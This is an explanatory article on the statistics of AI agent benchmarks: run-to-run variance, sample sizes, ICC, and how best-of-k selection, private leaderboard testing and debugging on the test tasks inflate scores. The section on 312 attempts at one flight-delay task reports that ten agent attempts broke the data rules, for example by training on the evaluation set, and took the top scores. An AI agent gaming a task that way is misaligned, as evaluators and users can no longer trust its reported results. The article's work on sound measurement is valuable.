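| Agent | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
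| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8 | 32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 25.2 |

A single run of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.6 could have scored 21.4% or 26.4%, and reporting only the best of ten runs would have overstated the model's average by 2.5 points. Across all twelve setups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of about 1.5.

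Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread of scores for any of the six agents, and increased it for four. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so this doesn't prove that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but it does undermine the common practice of running once at temperature 0. Temperature 0 can also change what the evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

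Attempts diverge early, and a single different word can lead to different commands and output, as in the two attempts at the Django task. At temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview's attempts in nano-agent typically diverged about 0.5% of the way through. At temperature 0, the median first difference came at token 56. If the chance of a first difference were the same at every token, it would be about 1.2% per token, and only about one pair in 500 would still match after 500 tokens, a tiny part of an agent's work.

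Most of these differences don't change the result. In a group of five attempts, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 15.5% of tasks every time (its pass^5), 37.4% some of the time, and 47.1% never (its pass@5 was 52.9%). Only tasks with mixed results make one run's score differ from another's. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which had a pass@1 of 63.5%, these made up 27.1% of tasks.

### Calculating the spread from individual tasks

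Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent solves task i, and let m be the average of these probabilities over N tasks. A single attempt counts as 1 or 0, so its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the attempts are independent, their variances add up. The score is their sum divided by N, which gives

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{1}{N}\left[m - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2\right]$$

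where s is the run-to-run standard deviation. The average of the squares $p_i^2$ equals $m^2$ plus the variance of the success rates across tasks, so

$$s^2 = \frac{m(1-m) - \text{Var}(p_i)}{N}$$

Without the Var($p_i$) term, this would be the variance for tasks that are all equally hard. Subtracting it accounts for tasks whose result is nearly certain. Suppose two agents average 50% on 500 tasks. One always solves the same 250 tasks and never the others, so its score never changes. The other solves each task half the time, so its score has a standard deviation of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points.

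For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, m is 0.344. If all tasks were equally hard for it, s would be 2.1 points. The measured s was 1.5 points, so Var($p_i$) is about 0.113, roughly half of m(1 − m).

An evaluator can estimate s in two ways from the same data. The obvious way is to calculate the standard deviation of the whole-run scores. The better way is to estimate the variance for each task. With n attempts per task and an observed success rate $\hat p_i$:

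$$\hat s^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n}{n-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$$

In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate from whole-run scores has about 500 times the variance of the task-level estimate, because it reduces 500 results to five numbers before measuring how much they vary. Both are still worth calculating, because if the whole-run scores vary clearly more than the task-level estimate predicts, something is affecting many attempts in a run at once, such as a busy provider or a full disk.

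### The same tasks or new ones

The run-to-run standard deviation describes reruns on the same tasks. Most readers also want to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, and the answer is less certain because the benchmark's developers might have happened to pick easier or harder ones. Let $w = m(1-m) - \text{Var}(p_i)$, the average variance within a task. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool, the variance of the average over R runs is

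$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{w}{R}\right]$$

More runs reduce only the w/R part. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs | For these 500 tasks | For new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Unlimited runs would narrow the uncertainty about new tasks by only 29%. The same calculation for Devstral-2 in nano-agent gives 14%. Zhou and colleagues found similar limits when 16 models each wrote programs for 99 problems, five times per prompt. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the intervals by 14% for the median model and by at most 23%. Their models wrote each program in one go at a low temperature, so agents could well vary more.

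Treating every attempt as independent can make an interval too narrow or too wide. Zhou and colleagues had 495 results per model and prompt, from 99 problems with five attempts each. An interval based on 495 independent results was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99.

This mistake can also make a comparison look significant when it isn't. Suppose agent A solves 12 tasks that agent B fails, and B solves 8 that A fails. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.5). If ten reruns give identical results and the evaluator counts them all, the totals become 120 to 80 and p falls below 0.01, even though the reruns add no new information. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses this kind of case to argue against counting reruns as independent data.

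Comparing two agents task by task on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty about new tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both agents score lower, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between them. Wang gives figures for models that score about 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Without matching the problems, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant. Matching lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs can therefore improve the precision of a comparison between two agents far more than the precision of one agent's score.

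### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agent A beats agent B on a fixed set of tasks, and gives each agent n runs. The difference between their averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The usual 5% test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to detect a true difference d in 80% of experiments, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

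$$d = 2.8\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,s^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

With the typical s of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 16 × 2.25/4 = 9 runs per agent. Detecting 1 point takes 16 × 2.25/1 = 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The number of runs also depends heavily on s. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs with the lowest s that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 0.7 points, and about 51 with the highest, 1.8 points.

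The rule assumes both agents have the same s. If they don't, 8(s_A² + s_B²) replaces 16s². The rule also assumes the evaluator chose n beforehand. An evaluator who keeps adding runs until the difference is significant will find false differences much more often than 5% of the time.

Because s² is w/N, the rule fixes the total number of attempts rather than the number of runs. Nine runs of 500 tasks are 4,500 attempts per agent. On a benchmark of 89 tasks with the same w, the standard deviation would be 3.6 points and the evaluator would need 51 runs, which is again about 4,500 attempts.

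### What intraclass correlation adds

Two agents can have the same average score but very different consistency. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) next to the score. It is the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{\text{Var}(p_i) + w} = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{m(1-m)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^2 = \frac{m(1-m)(1-\text{ICC})}{N}$$

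ICC ranges from 0, where all tasks are equally hard for the agent and knowing the task doesn't help predict the result, to 1, where each task always gives the same result. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. On 500 tasks, the agents' scores would have run-to-run standard deviations of about 1.2 and 1.7 points. Detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 5 runs per version for the more consistent agent and about 11 for the other.

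The paper reports 64 attempts at each question from two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions need reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. The table shows results for two models with web search. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures using the formula above.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
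| GAIA, hardest level (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 4.1 points |
| GAIA, hardest level (26) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 5.9 points |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 3.5 points |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 4.2 points |

GPT-5's score on GAIA varies more from run to run than GPT-4o's, which stays low because GPT-4o almost always fails. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as greater consistency. ICC compares the variation within tasks with the variation between them, so it also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. The better measure of how far a score might move is s.

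The paper also claims that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if ICC improves too, which seems too strict. On 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-5 had a lower ICC than GPT-4o but scored 13.8 points higher over 64 attempts per question. Chance variation between runs can't plausibly explain that gap on these questions, though 50 is a small sample for predicting how the models would do on others.

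ICC is most useful for planning, because it lets an evaluator calculate s for a different number of tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 attempts per task to estimate it, and at least 32 for the hardest questions. Their estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA fell gradually from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64 attempts. Much of this drop probably comes from their formula, which counts some of the luck within tasks as a difference between tasks when there are few attempts. Zhou and colleagues subtract that luck, and found that two or three runs gave an ICC accurate to about 0.1, which is good enough for deciding how many runs to do.

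### When more runs are a poor use of money

Repeated runs are expensive. At $1 per attempt, running two agents on 500 tasks costs $9,000 for nine runs each and $36,000 for 36 runs each. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for academic groups, including their own.

When an evaluator can run only part of a benchmark, more tasks are usually better than more runs per task. For a fixed number of attempts, variation between runs of the same task contributes equally to the standard error however the attempts are divided, but using more tasks also reduces uncertainty about performance on new ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10. One attempt at each of 400 tasks would lower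 it further.

This advice stops applying when there are no more tasks to run. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse*, in autumn 2025 the company Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of AIME25 ten times but the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once.

New tasks can also cost far more than attempts, since somebody has to write and check them. If a new task costs $c_p$ and an attempt costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs is

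$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{w}{\text{Var}(p_i)}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, w and Var($p_i$) are about equal. If a task costs 100 times as much as an attempt, it is therefore best to do about 10 runs per task. If a task costs only four times as much, it is better to do 2 runs per task and use more tasks. Precision changes slowly around the best number of runs, so the number doesn't have to be exact.

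One run per agent is enough when the difference is large. Setting n = 1 in the sample-size rule gives d = 4s, or 6 points when s is 1.5. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, so a single run of each would have shown which scaffold suited it better on those tasks. The evaluator can't estimate s from one run, but can take it from earlier runs of a similar agent on the same benchmark. Without earlier runs, the evaluator can assume that all tasks are equally hard, which makes s at most 2.2 points on 500 tasks. A true difference of 9 points is then large enough for one run each.

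## How keeping the best of several attempts inflates success

An evaluator who runs an agent ten times has ten scores and could publish any of them. The average is the best estimate of pass@1. The highest overestimates it, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell whether the run was lucky or typical. Keeping the best whole run usually adds a couple of percentage points, while keeping the best attempt at each task can add fifty.

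### Keeping the best run

Suppose the scores of identical runs follow a normal distribution with mean m and run-to-run standard deviation s. The expected highest score among k runs is

$$E[\max] = m + c_k\,s, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\;k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. For one run to win with a score of z, the other k − 1 runs must all score lower, which happens with probability Φ(z)^(k−1). The factor k is there because any of the k runs can be the winner. The table uses an s of 1.5 points, which is typical of what Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified.

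| Runs (k) | $c_k$ | Expected gain from keeping the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 points |

Most of the inflation is cheap, since going from 10 runs to 50 adds only another 1.1 points.

Even a small inflation can decide a comparison. Suppose two teams have equally good agents, and one publishes the best of its ten runs while the other publishes its only run. All eleven scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Ignoring ties, the team with ten runs publishes the higher score 10 times out of 11.

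Comparing agents by their best run of ten is unfair even when every agent gets ten runs, because agents with more variable scores gain more. Suppose two agents both average 50%, but their scores have standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.8 points, the lowest and highest values that Bjarnason and colleagues found. Their best runs of ten would average 51.1% and 52.8%, so the less consistent agent would look 1.7 points better.

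### Why the winner falls back

A run's score is the agent's average plus some luck. Choosing the highest score favours runs with good luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next run. If an agent averages 60% and its best run of ten reached 62.3%, the expected score of an eleventh run is still 60%. A team that sees this drop may look for a bug or blame the model provider even though nothing has changed.

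Sometimes the candidates really do differ, for example because a team has tried ten versions of its instructions to the model. Part of the winner's lead is then real. If the versions' true averages have a standard deviation of t, and each version gets one run, the winner's expected lead over the average version splits into two parts:

$$c_k\sqrt{t^2+s^2} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{c_k\,t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{c_k\,s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

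With ten versions, a t of 1 point and an s of 1.5 points, the winner can be expected to score 2.8 points above the average version, of which 0.9 are real and 1.9 are luck. Trying several versions was still worthwhile, because the winner is probably better than average. But if the team publishes the winning score, it overstates that version's performance by about 1.9 points. The team can correct this by running the chosen version again and publishing the new score, whatever it is. Luck will affect the new score too, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

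### Keeping the best attempt at each task

An evaluator who keeps the best attempt at each task is really measuring pass@k. If the agent solves a task with probability p, the chance of a recorded success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an agent solves each of 500 tasks with probability 0.3 and attempts the full set five times. Keeping the best attempt at each task raises its expected success rate from 30% to 83%, because a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. Keeping the best whole run would give an average of only 32.4%, because that run's failures still count and the standard deviation between runs is just √(0.21/500), or 2.05 points.

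Adding tasks reduces the inflation from keeping the best whole run, but not the inflation from keeping the best attempt at each task. With 2,000 tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation of a run's score, s, halves, so keeping the best of five runs adds 1.2 points instead of 2.4. Keeping the best of five attempts at each task still raises a 30% success rate to 83%.

Real agents gain less than this because they have almost no chance of solving some tasks, but the gain is still large. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 is 18.5 points higher than its pass@1, which is about ten times what it would gain from keeping the best of five whole runs.

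Keeping the best attempt at each task can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent called Steady always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the others, while one called Erratic has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt at each task, Steady scores 60% and Erratic averages 40%, so Steady is the better choice for anyone who gives an agent one attempt at each job. With the best of three attempts, Steady still scores 60%, but Erratic averages about 78%.

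### When best-of-k is a fair result

Some products make several attempts and deliver one. A coding tool could make five attempts at fixing a bug, run the project's existing tests on each patch, and deliver the patch that passes the most. The evaluator can then grade that patch with hidden tests. This gives a fair score for the whole tool if the tool chose the patch using only information it would have in deployment, the cost includes all five attempts, and the score is labelled "best of five, chosen by the project's own tests".

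Choosing among attempts by the grader's verdict inflates success because the customer has no hidden tests to choose with. Suppose a tool makes five attempts at a bug, and each independently has a 30% chance of fixing it. The chance that at least one patch is correct is 83%. If the tool uses the existing tests to choose a patch, and picks a correct one in 60% of those cases, its real success rate is about 50%. Reporting 83% would assume that the tool always recognises a correct patch. Picking at random would give 30%, so choosing with the existing tests adds about 20 percentage points.

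At $1 per attempt, gaining those 20 points by keeping the best of five raises the cost per fixed bug from $3.33 to $10. A customer may be happy to pay that for an urgent bug. But the fair comparison is with one long attempt given the same $5 budget, which could do as well or better.

In some fields, users have access to the grader too. A mathematician can keep running an agent until a proof-checking program accepts its formal proof. Selecting the attempt that passes is then legitimate, but the evaluator still has to report how many attempts failed.

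### What 312 attempts at one task showed

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the gain from selection by repeating a single task hundreds of times. The agent receives a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and eight facts about each flight, such as the carrier and the route. The agent must edit the program to improve its predictions.

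The program trains on 100,000 flights from 2005. The agent can test its changes on an evaluation set of 100,000 flights from 2006, and the final score comes from a *holdout* of one million flights from 2006 that no agent sees. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148.

Each attempt ran in its own container with four processor cores, 6 GB of memory and no network access except to the model. The agent could run 40 experiments of up to 120 seconds each within the overall limit of 18,000 processor-seconds. In the main study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and made 52 attempts with each of the six pairs.

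Scores varied more between attempts by the same pairing than between the pairings' averages. Among attempts that followed the rules, the six pairings' averages ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. To see what a small comparison would have shown, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took every possible set of three attempts from each of two pairings that used the same model. The weaker pairing had the higher average 28% to 44% of the time, depending on which two pairings were compared, against 50% for a random guess.

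Detecting the widest gap between two scaffolds on the same model would take about 66 attempts with each scaffold. That number is probably too low, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the widest gap after seeing the results, and the widest of several measured gaps tends to be inflated for the same reason as the best of several runs.

They also ran the three scaffolds with a larger model, GLM-5.3, again with 52 attempts each. The average rose by 0.0091, far more than chance would explain over so many attempts. But comparing a single attempt with each model would have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

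**The highest scores broke the rules.** Ten of the 312 attempts in the main study violated the task's data rules:

- Five trained on the labelled evaluation set, which the rules reserved for testing. They scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293.
- Five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were asked to predict, so each prediction depended on which other flights were in the batch. They scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036.

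These ten included the seven highest scores in the study, and the best attempt that followed the rules scored 0.7695. No attempt saw the holdout. The five that broke the rules by training on the evaluation set may really have predicted better, because they had learned from flights in the same year as the holdout.

Keeping the best of several attempts makes a rare violation much more likely to affect the reported result. The seven top attempts are only 2.2% of the 312, but drawing ten at random and keeping the highest score would give about a 20% chance of keeping one of the seven. Evaluators therefore need to reject attempts that broke the rules before choosing a winner. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this by tracing how each delivered program used the data and reading every suspicious case. A simpler test, which flagged programs that scored much higher on the evaluation set than on the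 holdout, would have missed two of the programs that trained on the evaluation set and excluded two that broke no rules.

**Choosing from a few attempts gave a better program than making only one.** Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated the result of making k attempts, discarding any that broke the rules, and keeping the program that scored best on the evaluation set. The table shows the kept program's holdout score.

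| Attempts | Median score | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Gain in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 | – |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 | 0.0081 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 | 0.0114 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 | 0.0136 |

The 95% interval for the gain from three attempts is 0.0063 to 0.0098. The 5th percentile rises much more than the 95th, so additional attempts mainly reduce the risk of a bad result. At the token prices in the study, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten cost roughly $8, not counting the work of checking for violations.

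This gain persists on a second test, unlike the best run's lead, because the team keeps a finished program that gets almost the same score each time somebody trains and tests it. The agent that wrote the program hasn't improved, and its next attempt will be another draw from the same distribution. So although three attempts are enough to find a better program, they are far too few to show which agent is better.

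Choosing by the grader would hardly have helped here. Within a pairing, the attempts ranked almost identically on the evaluation set and the holdout (rank correlation 0.99), and choosing on the holdout would have given the same medians. Most coding tasks don't have such a good substitute for the hidden tests.

**Only about a third of the improvement remained on flights from the following year.** Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also tested the programs, including those from the larger model, on a million flights from 2007. The average improvement over the original program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs that followed the rules did worse than the original, though none had on the 2006 holdout. The gain from keeping the best of three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The holdout couldn't have revealed these drops because it came from the same year as the flights the agents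 used to tune their programs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka didn't test why the gains shrank.

They also designed the selection policy after seeing the attempts' holdout results, which leaves room for choosing a policy that happens to look good. The risk seems modest, since the policy is simple and the median for the best of three stays between 0.7493 and 0.7499 whichever violations it excludes. But the 0.0081 gain is a retrospective result from one task, and a team shouldn't expect the same gain elsewhere.

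A model with a higher score can also be less useful. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka imagined a team with a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, that can review only the 5,000 most suspicious. A model with an AUC of 0.7695 would catch 562 positive cases, while one with a lower AUC of 0.7471 would catch 603. A team that selects among attempts should therefore rank them by the result it needs.

### Two solved problems or five

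FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports results for five models that each made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the other models solved none.

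Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying scaffolds. Across all attempts, the model solved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

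Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the additional attempts separately and states that they "are not a FrontierMath Erdős score". It includes them because any solution is of mathematical interest, and because repeated attempts give some idea of how much outcomes vary. Counting every attempt, the model solved 5 of 68 problems, or 7%. This figure isn't pass@k for any k, because the number of attempts, the budget and the scaffold varied from problem to problem. Comparing it with the other four models' 0% would also be unfair, because they had only one attempt at each problem.

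The repeated attempts also make the 3% more believable. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more than $300. It would therefore probably solve the same two problems in another run with the same limit, though a few attempts per problem can't rule out an occasional different result.

Problem 1 could easily have been counted as a third success. GPT-6 Astra disproved it during the benchmark run, but OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the harness calculated costs from those of an older model. The real prices were about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt, found that this solution had cost $405, and moved it to the additional results. The correction isn't perfect, because the agent saw spending figures that were far too low during the run and might have worked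 differently with accurate ones. But it lowered the score, and Adamczewski and Bloom applied the limit they had set beforehand.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. It labels each solution as coming from a benchmark run, another Epoch AI attempt or someone else. Many of the outside solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The total of 17 isn't a success rate for any model, because different people and systems produced the solutions under different conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the general problem with such announcements: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

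### Private testing before a leaderboard

Companies can also select among models before the public sees any score. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. The leaderboard ranks chat models rather than agents, but selection inflates its scores in the same way.

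*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Singh and colleagues saw no private versions from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could change its score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

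LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider may test several versions, that the scores of the identical copies agreed within their margins of error, and that the paper greatly exaggerated the advantage. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each gave a gain of about 11 points.

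LMArena is right that chance could easily produce the 17-point gap between the identical copies. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score and about 15 for the difference between them. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps only its highest score is exploiting this chance variation.

The expected-maximum formula gives a rough estimate of the inflation. For 27 identical versions, $c_k$ is about 2.0, so with a standard error of 11 points, the best score would be inflated by about 22 points. LMArena's figure of 11 points from 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 27 would then be inflated by about 10.

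Both estimates are far below the largest one in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. These figures contradict each other, because testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain in the same simulation. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would also require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times what chance produced for the identical copies, so the simulated versions must have differed a great deal in quality.

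In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argues that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between versions, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. The example of the ten sets of instructions has the same split between real and lucky parts, and LMArena is right that the real part isn't an error in the released model's score. But it can still make the leaderboard a misleading comparison of companies, because a company that tests 27 versions can pick the one that best suits the Arena's voters, while a rival with one version has no choice to make.

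LMArena also argues that the lucky part of a score disappears because visitors keep voting after the release. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. A lucky 11 points from 3,000 test votes would fall to 6.6 after 2,000 new votes and to 2.2 after 12,000. In its response, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The site is now called Arena, and under its current policy (Arena, 2026), the score of any anonymously tested model stays preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release.

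Collecting fresh votes on the winning version corrects its score but doesn't reveal how the other versions scored. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that LMArena didn't address this point in its first reply. If companies can quietly withdraw dozens of versions, the public loses useful information about how reliably they build good models. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and limiting how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three.

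Publishing every score would matter even more for agent benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks than for Chatbot Arena, where new votes move a lucky score back towards the model's true rating. If a company runs SWE-bench Verified ten times in private and publishes the best result, the extra 2.3 points stay in the table until somebody pays for another run.

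## Debugging on the test tasks, and freezing the agent before measurement

Running an agent a second time exposes a lucky score because the luck doesn't repeat, but it exposes much less if someone has changed the agent between runs. For example, a developer might read a failed attempt, rewrite the prompt and run the same tasks again, then add a tool after the next failure and extend the time limit after another. Each change responds to those tasks, so the agent gradually fits them, even if the developer never deliberately picks the highest score.

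### How debugging fits an agent to its tasks

Suppose a developer runs 20 variants of an agent once each on the same 100 tasks. None of the changes makes any difference, and every variant has a 50% chance of solving each task. One run's score then has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100), or 5 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect a best score of about 59%. A new run of the winning variant will score 50% on average.

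The developer will probably see this as progress, because the best score so far never goes down and each new record follows a sensible change made in response to a real failure. After the first run, the next 19 can be expected to set two or three new records.

Other fixes do work, but only on the tasks that prompted them. Anthropic describes a fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, in which a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for the script at one particular path. If a developer adds that path to the agent's prompt, the agent will pass this task in every future run, but this won't help with any other task.

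Suppose all 20 variants share fixes of this kind for ten of the 100 tasks, and these fixes raise the success rate on those ten from 50% to 100%.

| What the developer measures | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Best of the 20 runs | 64% |
| A fresh run on the same tasks | 55% |
| A run on new tasks of the same kind | 50% |

A rerun removes the 9 points of luck, but only new tasks show that the other 5 points don't carry over. The gains from many real fixes carry over in part. Repairing a tool that crashes on long files, for example, helps with any task that has long files, but results on the old tasks can't show how common long files are elsewhere.

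Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, call this "benchmark-specific adaptation". They say it can enter through prompts, scaffolds, tool use, timeouts, the handling of software dependencies and rules for recovering from errors. It isn't cheating, and a team that never debugged would ship a worse agent. But it is a mistake to report the score on the debugging tasks as if it predicted the score on others.

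### Why seeing only the total score is enough

Hiding the transcripts from the developer helps but doesn't solve the problem. A cheat who can't read any of the questions on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions can still raise their score by submitting 20 random answer sheets and learning only each sheet's total. Keeping the best sheet gives about 59%. Reversing every sheet that scored below 50 and then answering each question by majority vote among the 20 sheets gives about 64% on average, or about 79% with 100 sheets. The same method of guessing would still score 50% on new questions.

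Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) why this case is harder than ordinary selection. A statistician can correct for the number of variants if the team lists them all before testing any. That correction no longer works once earlier results determine what the team tests next.

Dwork and colleagues propose a method, Thresholdout, that limits what the developer learns about the held-out data. The developer works freely on one dataset and uses an algorithm to check whether a result also holds on the held-out set. If the two results are close, the developer learns only that. If they aren't, the algorithm returns the held-out result with random noise added. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the developer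 doesn't overfit too often.

A simpler argument in the same paper shows how much the size matters. Suppose the developer receives k yes-or-no answers about the held-out tasks, such as "Did the agent score above 60%?" These answers can lead to at most $2^k$ different final agents. If each of those agents has a probability of at most β of getting a misleading held-out score, then

$$P(\text{the final agent's score misleads}) \le 2^k\,\beta$$

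A score is "misleading" here if it is at least 10 points too high. For n held-out tasks drawn at random, with one independent attempt at each, a standard bound gives $\beta \le e^{-2n(0.1)^2}$. With 500 tasks and ten answers, the probability of a misleading score is below 5%. With 50 tasks and ten answers, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a method by Blum and Hardt that applies similar reasoning to competition leaderboards.

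Too much tuning can also make the system itself worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. For each dataset, a program adjusted a model's settings step by step to reduce the error estimated from those examples. On average, the estimated error kept falling, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. In their tests on other data, the effect was often as large as the difference between competing learning algorithms.

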